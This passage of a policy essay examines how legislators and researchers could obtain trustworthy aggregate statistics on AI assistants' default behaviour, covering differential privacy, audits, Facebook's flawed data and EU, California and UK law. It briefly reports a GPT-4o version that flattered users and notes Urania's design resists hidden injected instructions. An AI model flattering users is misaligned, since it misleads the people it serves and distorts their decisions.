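The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, then e^ε is about 1.04, so including or leaving out Dana's conversation changes the probability of any possible report by at most about 4 percent. This holds even if the attacker has read every other conversation in the records or planted some of them. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows, because e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

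To publish a count under this rule, a company can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. One conversation can change the count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which gives it this standard deviation:

√2 / ε = 1.414 / 0.04 ≈ 35

Suppose a company uses its whole privacy budget of 0.04 on a single count. If 50,000 people asked about leaving a partner, noise of 35 would be 0.07 percent of the total, too little to matter. If only 50 people asked, the same noise would be about 70 percent of the total, and about one time in seven the published figure would be below zero or above 100.

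The noise also makes it harder to work out a withheld figure by subtraction. Suppose a report shows that in a group of 100 conversations, Claude advised 70 people to stay and 29 to leave, and the company withholds the third category because it is too small. Any reader can work out that it contains one person. Anthropic acknowledges that this can happen with its data, and treats it as a harm only if it leads to something worse, such as revealing who the person is. With noise in every figure, the reader couldn't be sure that the third category contained anyone.

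### How Urania works

Noise is easy to add to a number and hard to add to a sentence. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a method from Google Research that gets around this by turning conversations into counts of keywords and writing the descriptions from those. Dana's conversation would go through these steps:

1. **Summary and embedding.** A language model summarises the conversation, and the system turns the summary into an embedding, as Clio does.
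2. **Private clustering.** A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, adding noise so that no single conversation can move a centre much. The system then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. **Size check.** The system adds noise to each group's size and drops the group if the noisy size is below a threshold.
4. **Keyword selection.** A model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from the group and picks up to five words for each from a fixed list of about 200. For Dana, these might be "relationships", "advice" and "trust". The system counts the words, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
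5. **Description.** Another model writes a title and two sentences from those keywords alone.

The last model is never given a conversation, so instructions that an attacker hides in the text can't make it reveal one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how language models behave, so even someone who mistrusts them can rely on it.

The proof adds up the budgets of the separate steps, so if clustering uses ε₁, the size check ε₂ and the keywords ε₃, the whole procedure satisfies differential privacy with a budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. Counting keywords in a thousand groups uses no more of the budget than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to only one group. The last step uses none of the budget, because further calculation on already protected results can't make them less private.

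The keyword list needs protection too, because a rare word on it could show that somebody had used it. Liu and colleagues either build the list from public chats or keep only words that appear in enough private chats, according to a count with noise added. A word such as "coercion" might therefore be missing from the list, even if it describes the conversations a value-setter wants to find.

### How much detail Urania loses

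Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many topics in the copy's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The totals below are the sums of the budgets for clustering, keywords, group sizes and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
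| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest private settings. The noise made it harder to find good centres, and some centres ended up with no conversations near them.

The setting that preserved most topics offered almost no formal protection. With an ε of 17, one conversation could in principle make a particular report 24 million times as likely. The real effect is probably far smaller, because the formula describes the worst case, but the evidence for privacy then comes again from testing rather than from the formula.

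Liu and colleagues ran such a test on 100 invented conversations, one of which was sometimes about a sensitive medical subject. They checked whether an attacker could tell from the summaries when that subject was present. Guessing would score 0.5. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania, with an ε of 21, and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce that difference.

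Annamalai and colleagues provide stronger evidence in Urania's favour, though Kairouz co-wrote both papers. When their copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were always right. Against a version of Urania, those answers were right 65 percent of the time with an ε of 50 and 48 percent with an ε of 25. Annamalai and colleagues consider both values of ε too large for real use.

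The descriptions also lost some meaning. In one conversation, the user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Clio put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time, perhaps because broad titles sound comprehensive. When the model scored each description separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. With scores this low, a legislator has little reason to trust either system's labels on a subject as delicate as leaving a partner.

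### The Gemini image study

In November 2026, Google researchers published a much larger application of the method, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026). They used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations, from 90 days in early 2026, in which people made or edited images with Google's assistant Gemini. The system sorted the conversations into about 800 groups under five headings, including social sharing, marketing and education, and the researchers dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations. A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had asked to remove a person from the picture.

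Nobody looked at an image or read an individual request. The paper's total privacy budget was at most 0.04, with a δ of zero, over a hundred times stricter than the strictest setting in Urania's first tests.

Random sampling probably explains much of why so many groups survived such a small budget. Each conversation entered the analysis by chance, so an attacker can't be sure Dana's was in the sample. If each conversation had a 1 percent chance of selection, for example, the researchers could analyse the sample with an ε of about 1.6 and keep the overall ε at 0.04. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 1 instead of 35.

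However, sampling still leaves out small groups. A group of 50 conversations would probably contribute one or none to a 1 percent sample. A group would need about 5,000 conversations in the full records to reach the study's minimum of 50 in the sample.

The guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If Dana had 100 conversations with Gemini in those three months, the limit on what the report could reveal about all of them together would be an ε of 4, or a factor of about 55. She might reasonably care more about her whole history than about any single conversation, particularly if she keeps returning to the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open research problem. A developer could count only one conversation per user, but would then lose information about people who come back repeatedly.

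The results describe requests in some detail. Nearly 80 percent of conversations in the social groups involved pictures of people, and users in those groups started over from scratch about twice as often as they asked for a small change. But Tucker-Ray and colleagues used only the text of requests, so they couldn't measure what Gemini produced. A legislator who wanted to judge Gemini's defaults couldn't learn from the study how often it refused to alter a photograph of a real person. The guarantee would have allowed that question, since "Did the model refuse?" has a yes-or-no answer, like the other 21 questions.

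Tucker-Ray and colleagues also couldn't check the labels by reading conversations, and they say the results show directions and rough rankings rather than precise values. This caution matters for the country tables, where Somalia ranks first for requests to change the lighting, with 28.4 percent, and Malaysia second, with 28.3 percent. A difference that small could easily come from noise, sampling or classifier mistakes.

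### Small groups and rare harms

Privacy protections weaken evidence about unusual cases the most, and some of an AI's default responses matter mostly because of those cases. For example, a balanced list of considerations may be fine for nearly everyone who asks about a break-up but dangerous for a few people with violent partners.

Anthropic's study of people who hand over decisions to Claude found severe reality distortion in 0.076 percent of interactions. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations like those in its pilot would contain about 190 cases. If 2 percent of them were in Polish, there would be about four, and a regulator in Warsaw would learn nothing about them from a report that left out groups smaller than 50. With a privacy budget of 0.04 for this one count and no added privacy from sampling, the noise would be nearly a fifth of the worldwide count and almost nine times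 the Polish count.

A larger sample would make the noise matter much less, because the noise stays the same size as the count grows. At the same rates, 100 million conversations would include about 76,000 cases worldwide and 1,520 in Polish, and noise of 35 would be about 2 percent of the Polish total. Analysing that many conversations would cost about $49,000 at Clio's 2024 prices. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can measure some very rare harms without giving up strong privacy. The classifier's false alarms would probably distort the result more than the noise would.

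More data can't help when the group is small. If only 40 people in a country ask Claude about leaving a particular closed religious community, no report can describe accurately and precisely how Claude treated them while hiding whether any particular person was among them. Some of them might agree to show their conversations to a researcher, which would be a better way to study such a group than a published table.

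Follow-up questions also use up the privacy budget. If outsiders ask ten questions about the same conversations and the total ε must stay at 0.04, each question gets 0.004, and the standard deviation of the noise in each count rises from about 35 to about 350. A developer can start a new budget with the next quarter's conversations, but if Dana appears in both quarters, her overall protection gets weaker.

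Combinations of categories are another weak point. A value-setter who wants to know how Claude answers young women who mention violence needs data that combines age, gender, topic and response. *SHIP* (2026), which introduces a newer differentially private method and uses Urania as one of its baselines, points out that earlier work mostly publishes separate counts for each attribute. A legislator can't work out from separate counts how Claude answered this group.

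It makes sense for the limits to depend on the subject. In Anthropic's example, narrowing a group down to twenty real people would matter much less if they liked swimming than if they wanted advice on ending a relationship. Mehta likewise recommends higher thresholds for subjects such as mental health and legal advice. But higher thresholds would remove the most detail from the subjects where value-setters may need it most.

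### Surveillance and exposed communities

Some people may object to the analysis itself, however well a company protects the results. To count how many people ask about leaving a partner, a company must have a model read their conversations, including those of people who would have refused permission. Adding noise to the published total doesn't change that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only what a company publishes and doesn't address the risks of collecting so many conversations in one place. Anthropic's list of privacy harms also excludes its own internal use of Clio, including its searches for abuse.

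Anthropic answers that publishing nothing would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind". It adds that nobody, including its own staff, sees the underlying conversations in research runs. Tucker-Ray and colleagues similarly say they couldn't have done their study if it had required looking at people's pictures.

These replies work fairly well against the claim that public reports make surveillance worse. The companies already keep conversations and run classifiers on them, so ending the reports would mostly deprive the public of information the companies can get anyway. The replies are weaker against the objection that companies shouldn't keep the conversations at all, because a regular duty to publish statistics could give companies a reason to keep more data for longer.

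Mehta says people might stop asking about domestic violence, immigration law or misconduct at work if they know their questions could end up in published statistics. *CanaryBench* doesn't measure this effect, and most users may never hear of such reports. Mehta suggests letting people opt out, which seems fair to them. But if people with violent partners opt out more often than others, the report will make domestic violence look rarer than it is.

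Differential privacy also does not protect communities. Suppose a report showed that speakers of a minority language ask unusually often about same-sex relationships. Removing any one speaker's conversation would hardly change the figure, so the guarantee would hold, but a hostile government could still use the figure to justify a crackdown.

Anthropic counts facts about a group as a privacy harm if the group is so narrow that belonging to it exposes people. Its example is a local congregation. It doesn't count facts about large anonymous populations, such as the fact that some Claude users are looking for jobs, because the research is meant to find such patterns. It says the people who design and approve each study should deal with other risks to groups.

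This rule is sensible for job hunters, but it offers less protection to a persecuted minority of several hundred thousand people, whose neighbours already know who belongs to it. In the pilot, Anthropic staff made the final decision on what to release, and they may not know which facts are dangerous in a country where they have never lived.

Keeping such figures secret also has a drawback, because a regulator needs separate figures for this minority to find out whether Claude refuses its questions more often than other people's. A developer could sometimes publish how the model behaved without publishing what people asked. For example, it could give Claude's overall refusal rate for each language and leave out the subjects and the number of conversations. The regulator could then see whether Claude refuses speakers of the minority language more often, while the government would learn very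 little about their questions.

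## Whether outsiders can obtain the reports and trust them

A regulator who wants Claude's refusal rates by language has to ask Anthropic for them. The company can usually say no, and if it says yes, she can't check the figures against the conversations. Researchers who study social media have worked under these conditions for years, and some of the data they got from Facebook was badly wrong, apparently by accident.

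### How an accurate table can mislead

Suppose a developer correctly counts how often its model tells people to leave a partner when they ask whether they should.

| Quarter | Share of these conversations in which the model said to leave |
|---|---|
| First | 8% |
| Second | 9% |
| Third | 18% |
| Fourth | 10% |

The developer could truthfully report either that the rate fell by nearly half between the third and fourth quarters or that it rose by 25% over the year. A legislator who saw only the first statement would think the model was becoming more cautious.

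The wording of the category matters as much as the period. "Told the user to leave" might fit 10 percent of the conversations, and "encouraged the user to consider leaving" might fit 30 percent. The developer could also give the figure as a share of all conversations. If one conversation in 500 raises the question, 10 percent becomes 0.02 percent, which makes the advice seem too rare to matter.

An accurate report can also mislead readers about people it doesn't cover. OpenAI Signals leaves out users under 18 and business accounts, so a similar table on break-ups would not cover teenagers or a counselling service that runs its own assistant on the same model.

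The choice of topic is harder for a reader to notice, because she doesn't know what else the developer measured. Imagine that it tracks 20 kinds of behaviour, that none of them has really changed, and that each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to improve by luck. The chance that at least one seems to improve is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Chance affects the results less when they come from millions of conversations, but some behaviours will still improve while others get worse, and the developer can choose which to report.

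Finally, a report can come too late. Anthropic announced the first results of its pilot with outside researchers about three months after the last conversation studied. That is quick for research, but OpenAI released and withdrew within a week the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. A legislature could easily vote on a default using figures for a model that is no longer available.

A company's reports can favor good results without anyone being dishonest. A team that has fixed a problem will want to report the improvement, and a company lawyer who reads the draft will probably object more to the bad figures than to the good ones.

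### Why developers publish and why they hold back

When Anthropic introduced Clio, Tamkin and colleagues admitted that developers face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when the public would benefit. They also worried that some users would find a system like Clio invasive, but thought it better to disclose it than to build it quietly.

Competition is a good reason to withhold a list of what customers do. It seems a weaker reason to withhold figures on how a model behaves, because a competitor can learn a lot about that by questioning the model. Developers probably have more to fear from reporters and courts. If a company admitted that its model had told thousands of people to leave their partners, journalists could report it and plaintiffs could use it as evidence, while a competitor that had never counted would look blameless. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy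 group that wants researchers to have chat records, similarly warns that some companies may be reluctant to help if their competitors don't.

Developers also have reasons to publish. Anthropic hoped that its disclosures would encourage a wider culture of openness, and OpenAI wanted to counter isolated anecdotes. Good figures can make a company more trusted and may persuade legislators not to step in. These motives favour reassuring reports, though both companies have also published uncomfortable numbers, such as Anthropic's on sycophancy and OpenAI's on possible psychosis or mania. Both reported these numbers alongside news that a newer model did better, so a regulator might wonder whether they would have published them if it had done worse.

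### Facebook's missing users

Facebook once gave academics what was in effect an aggregate report on web links that people had posted publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It shared the data, a table of about ten trillion cells, through a research consortium called Social Science One. The table gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each link, broken down by users' age, gender, country and political leaning.

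In September 2021, Facebook disclosed that the US figures covered only about half of its US users. It had accidentally left out everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect. Researchers had already been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired the consortium, said that dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to a report reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

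Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, found the error when he noticed that the data Facebook had given researchers didn't match its public report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). If Facebook hadn't published that report, the mistake might have lasted much longer.

One team then reran its analysis on the corrected data. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, estimated what share of clicks on Facebook went to fake news in December 2018:

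| Source | Share of clicks going to fake news |
|---|---|
| Facebook's original data | 10% |
| Facebook's corrected data | 7% |
| A representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen | 2.5% |

The missing users clicked on fake news less than the others, so leaving them out made Facebook look worse than it was. This is some evidence that the omission was an accident.

The table also shows a larger distortion that didn't come from a mistake. Even the corrected data overstated fake news nearly threefold, because it included only links with at least 100 public shares. Among links that people see, fake news is more likely to be shared publicly, so it was more likely to meet that minimum. Allen and colleagues had described this problem in print before Facebook disclosed the error.

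Reports on AI models could go wrong in the same way, because an aggregation threshold that hides small groups can also change an average. If a model refuses most often on subjects that few people raise, a report that drops small groups will make refusals look rarer than they are. A developer could avoid this by calculating the overall refusal rate before dropping any groups.

### The 2020 election studies

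Meta, Facebook's parent company, also let academics run experiments on its users during the 2020 US election, and published the first four papers with them in July 2023. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta claims that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" throughout.

The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who watched about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for later collaborations (discussed in Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023).

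The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on the design and the conclusions. But Meta paid for the research and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics never had the raw data on their own computers, though they could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it.

Meta also wouldn't let the researchers test new feeds that it would have had to build, though they could compare the usual feed with a chronological one. This may be the most serious restriction for someone who wants to change a model's default, because she will often want to test a response the developer hasn't chosen, such as a direct opinion where the model now gives a list.

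The academics also had trouble finding out what data they could ask for. One team wanted data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him that their colleagues would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta supplied virtually all the data the academics requested. Both accounts could be true, because the academics would have requested only data they thought existed.

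Meta influenced the order of publication too. Its staff recommended first finishing the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. This had ordinary reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies and easier to place in a leading journal. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Meta's Nick Clegg said the results added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone don't cause polarisation. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

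### A default that changed during the experiment

One of the four papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), led to a longer dispute. Researchers randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020. Those users saw more political and untrustworthy content than users who kept the normal feed, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

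But for much of that time, Meta had altered the normal feed. At the start of November, it made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group. Courthouse News reported that they estimated the new algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 percent.

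The experiment still fairly compares the time-ordered feed with the feed Facebook was running that autumn. But it is weak evidence about Facebook's usual feed, and a reader could easily have concluded from it that the usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

An experiment on an AI model's defaults could fail in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions overnight and then replaced the model. If an outside group had been comparing two ways of answering Dana that week, its results would have mixed answers given under several defaults. The group could allow for this only if OpenAI gave it a dated record of such changes, publicly or privately.

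Meta's permission also didn't last. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that no similar partnership studied the 2024 election and that Meta had made its platforms harder for academics to study. A developer that invites outsiders to study its model could likewise turn them away the next year.

### How outsiders could check a report

Several kinds of check could make published figures more trustworthy, and each would catch different problems.

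| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its questions, definitions and dates in advance | A quarter or category chosen because it looks good; results that never appear | Missing records; a poor question |
| An auditor reruns the analysis on the developer's servers | Wrong arithmetic, invented figures, undisclosed filters | Records already missing from the data the auditor receives |
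| An auditor plants test conversations with known answers | Users who drop out of the data; classifier mistakes | Mistakes on real conversations that are unlike the tests |
| All developers use the same definitions | A flattering definition; one company whose figures look odd | Mistakes that every company makes |

Publishing questions in advance, or *pre-registration*, is common in medicine and psychology, where researchers usually don't have their data yet. A developer already has its logs and could check them before choosing its questions. It would therefore need to register questions about future conversations, such as what share of adults in the European Union its model will, over the next quarter, tell to leave a partner. It would also need to name a publication date, so that outsiders would notice if it didn't publish the figure.

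An auditor could work somewhat as researchers do with Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring drugs. According to the Center for Humane Technology, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in queries and receive only the answers. That protects patients, but an auditor of a developer's reports would need to see more than answers. Someone who correctly reran every analysis on Facebook's table would have got the same wrong results. To find the error, they would have had to compare the number of users in the table with another count, such as Facebook's own total for active users. On a developer's servers, an auditor could compare the number of conversations in the analysis with the number in the company's traffic records.

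An auditor could also check for false alarms by reading some of the conversations that a classifier flagged. This would let an outsider read some users' private chats, so the developer would need a legal basis and probably the users' consent.

An auditor who plants conversations to check a developer's report may learn nothing from the published total. Suppose she opens ordinary accounts and holds 1,000 conversations with a model, which refuses in 300 of them. If the developer then draws a random sample of 250,000 from a billion conversations, the sample will probably contain none of hers. Even if the developer counted every conversation, 300 extra refusals could be impossible to distinguish from ordinary weekly changes.

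She would have to keep her list of accounts secret until the report was final, then trace them through the developer's system. If some stage had dropped her accounts, it had probably dropped other people's too. An auditor could have found Facebook's error this way by planting accounts with no political activity. She could also run the developer's classifier on her conversations. If it found 270 of the 300 refusals, she could estimate that it catches about 90 percent of refusals like those in her tests, give or take three or four points.

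The developer would need to agree to this beforehand, because its abuse systems might ban her accounts. It would also have good reason to be careful whom it trusted, because attackers can use planted conversations to extract other users' secrets.

Shared definitions would make companies' figures easier to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for programming that differ by a factor of eight, largely because they counted different things. If both had to report how often their models refuse questions about medicines, using the same wording and units, a large gap would be more likely to reflect a real difference between the models. A company would also lose less by publishing an embarrassing figure if its competitors had to publish theirs. But developers may then train their models to do well on the agreed measure without improving the models' advice.

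Outsiders can also compare two sources, as Giglietto did. He relied partly on data that Facebook had shared only with researchers, but a similar check on an AI model could use a published report and donated chat histories. If a developer reported that its model almost never refuses health questions, researchers could count the refusals in the donated histories. Donors aren't typical users, so a small difference would mean little, but a tenfold difference would need an explanation.

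### What European law requires

The strongest legal right to usage data is probably in Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI has four months to comply, so its new duties start in practice in January 2027. As of December 2026, researchers can't yet rely on them.

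*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request data that helps them understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge how the company handles them. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This second right has been more useful on social media, where people post in public, but most of what people write to ChatGPT is private.

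Vetted researchers may not be able to study Dana's question. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision doesn't appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess even without a separate designation.

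If that argument succeeds, a researcher could plausibly request data on how ChatGPT answers people in abusive relationships, because the risks the Act covers include harm to mental wellbeing. She would have more trouble requesting data on a default that is contested but not obviously risky, such as whether the model treats dreams as meaningful. A legislator would have to work with a vetted researcher, because legislators don't have the right of access themselves. There is a partial precedent for using vetted access to study how an AI system affects its users. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

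Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose models. Article 91 allows it to demand documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a company is complying, and Article 92 allows it to run its own evaluation of a model. Companies that make the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

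The Commission could probably use Article 91 to request figures on how a model behaves in real use, if the figures were relevant to one of these duties. But the Act doesn't require developers to publish such figures regularly, and the Commission must keep companies' confidential information secret. The public might benefit only indirectly, if officials who had seen the figures made better decisions.

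### California and the United Kingdom

California comes closest to requiring an aggregate report on a model's conduct. Under Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, companies that run companion chatbots must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish data from the reports.

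Referrals are part of the chatbot's behavior, and whether to make one is partly a question of values, so an outside value-setter would want this figure. On its own, it will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 referrals, its chatbot may have made them in nearly every conversation where somebody mentioned suicide or in one out of ten. The law doesn't require companies to report the number of such conversations, which would show the rate. A rise from one year to the next could mean that the chatbot had become more careful, that more users were in distress, or just that it had more users.

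The law also covers only chatbots that can meet people's social needs, and it exempts those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. General assistants like ChatGPT and Claude may fall under it because people use them for companionship, but their makers could dispute that the law covers them.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give researchers information about online safety. The Act creates no right to data by itself, so researchers depend on those regulations. The Act's scope follows the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search service, which would raise the same doubt about ordinary conversation as in the EU.

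### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could in principle do much of what an auditor would. A month later, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, one of the groups in its pilot, had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

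METR probably won't see users' conversations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data will remain off limits, along with legally privileged information and the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, says Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's reports. On that version, METR might be able to read conversations as long as it didn't publish anything from them. Neither article says whether "customer data" includes internal statistics such as Clio's results. If it doesn't, METR could check, without reading any conversations, whether Anthropic's published figures match the ones Anthropic's staff use.

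METR's publication rights are better than those in the pilot. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. But METR examines Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, so it would have little reason to find out how Claude answers people like Dana unless somebody thought those answers were dangerous.

Other evaluators will have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level will need its approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business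 with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

OpenAI's promise is also voluntary, and the company will have considerable control over what its evaluators see and publish. Neither promise requires the company to include usage data or gives legislators a way to send the evaluators questions.

### Conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over

Courts can force a developer to hand over the conversations themselves. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how ChatGPT used their articles in its replies. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search those conversations and hand over only the relevant ones, saying that almost none were related to the case. A district judge upheld the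 order in January 2026.

These 20 million conversations are far more than any developer has given researchers voluntarily. If people seek relationship guidance from ChatGPT as often as Anthropic found they do from Claude, about 140,000 of the conversations involve it. The publishers' experts could in principle count how often ChatGPT took a side. But the court's protective order limits who may see the records and what they may do with them, so a legislator can't ask them for that count. The sample also ends in November 2024, before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

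The people in those conversations had no say in this. Earlier in the same case, from May to September 2025, the court required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Removing names gives users only limited protection. A court can justify this intrusion as necessary to decide a particular dispute, but it would be harder to justify as a routine way to find out how a model gives advice.

Lawsuits over individual harm produce another kind of evidence. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. In court filings, the family quotes parts of the conversations and says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, argues that the public shouldn't need a death and a lawsuit to learn such things. The filings give outsiders a detailed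 view of how one user's conversations changed over several months, which no aggregate report has offered. But outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own estimates of how many other users had conversations like his.

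## Whether usage evidence shows which default is right

Even if the legislator could get any figure she asked for and had good reason to trust them all, she might still not know whether an assistant should give Dana its opinion. Developers often treat their records as a qualification for choosing defaults, and campaigners for access want the records so that others can choose. Both seem to assume that anyone who studied the records for long enough would learn which default is right.

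A sceptic can reject this assumption on two grounds. The *causal gap* is that records show what people did under the default they got, not what they would have done under another. The *normative gap* is that even if we knew exactly what each default would lead to, we would still have to decide which result was better. Larger samples, stronger privacy and honest auditors would not close either gap.

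### When every group improves and the total gets worse

A developer might change how its model handles sensitive subjects, such as relationships and health, and publish how often users object to a reply.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive conversations, as a share of all conversations | 10% | 30% |
| Users object, in sensitive conversations | 20% | 15% |
| Users object, in other conversations | 5% | 4% |
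| Users object, overall | 6.5% | 7.3% |

The overall rates come from weighting each kind of conversation by its share of use:

Before: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%

After: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 4% = 7.3%

Objections became less common in both kinds of conversation but more common overall, because sensitive conversations, in which users object more often, now make up a larger share of use. If that share had stayed at 10 percent, the overall objection rate would have fallen to 5.1 percent. A legislator who saw only the overall rate would conclude that users disliked the change.

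She could also draw the wrong conclusion even with the whole table. Suppose the people who already asked sensitive questions still object 20 percent of the time, and they account for a third of the sensitive conversations after the change. The other two-thirds come from newcomers with milder problems, who object 12.5 percent of the time. The overall rate falls from 20 to 15 percent, although the new default hasn't made anyone less likely to object. The table can't show whether this happened, or whether the newcomers came because the model had become more willing to talk or because a competitor had raised its prices.

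### What a randomised comparison adds

If users were randomly assigned the old or new default, newcomers and a competitor's prices would affect both groups about equally, so neither could explain a difference in objections.

The developer should compare people rather than conversations, because the default can change how many conversations people have. If Dana gives up after one irritating list, and someone who likes the new default talks to the AI every night for a month, an average over conversations would count Dana's objection once and the other person's satisfaction thirty times.

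*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) shows how such a comparison can follow people after the chat. Researchers had chatbots talk with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. After participants consented, the researchers randomly assigned them to conditions, including a control group that didn't chat with a bot. They then measured everyone's behaviour on Reddit, including how toxic their comments were and whether moderators removed any in the following month. The conversations did not measurably reduce toxic behaviour. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbots with any improvement, since people often calm down anyway after posting something unusually nasty.

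A randomised comparison covers only the defaults chosen for testing, and usually only a few weeks of use. It can also miss effects that appear only once everyone has the new default. For example, if it became widely known that an assistant asks about violence at home, some violent people would start checking their partners' chats.

### Publishing figures from before and after a change

A developer that changes a default for everyone at once has no comparison group, but it could publish figures from before and after the change. An average for each period would not be enough to show whether the change had an effect. If the objection rate had been falling by 0.2 percentage points a week for ten weeks before the change, and kept falling at the same rate for ten weeks after it, the second average would be two points lower than the first even if the change did nothing.

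An *interrupted time series* deals with this by asking whether the results departed from their earlier trend. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses the method to study how activity on the programming site Stack Overflow changed after ChatGPT's release. For a single group of users, the model can be written as:

expected result in week t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃P(t − t₀)

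Here t₀ is the week of the change, and P is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the weekly trend before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump relative to that trend, and β₃ is the change in the trend. In the example of falling objections, β₁ is −0.2 and both β₂ and β₃ are zero, so the change had no visible effect.

The method needs exact dates. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), outside researchers compared petitions from before and after a petition website began A/B testing an AI feature. They couldn't interpret later changes because they didn't know how the test period differed from the full launch. They concluded that the AI changed what people wrote but not how their petitions fared. A default could likewise greatly change a model's replies without changing what users do next.

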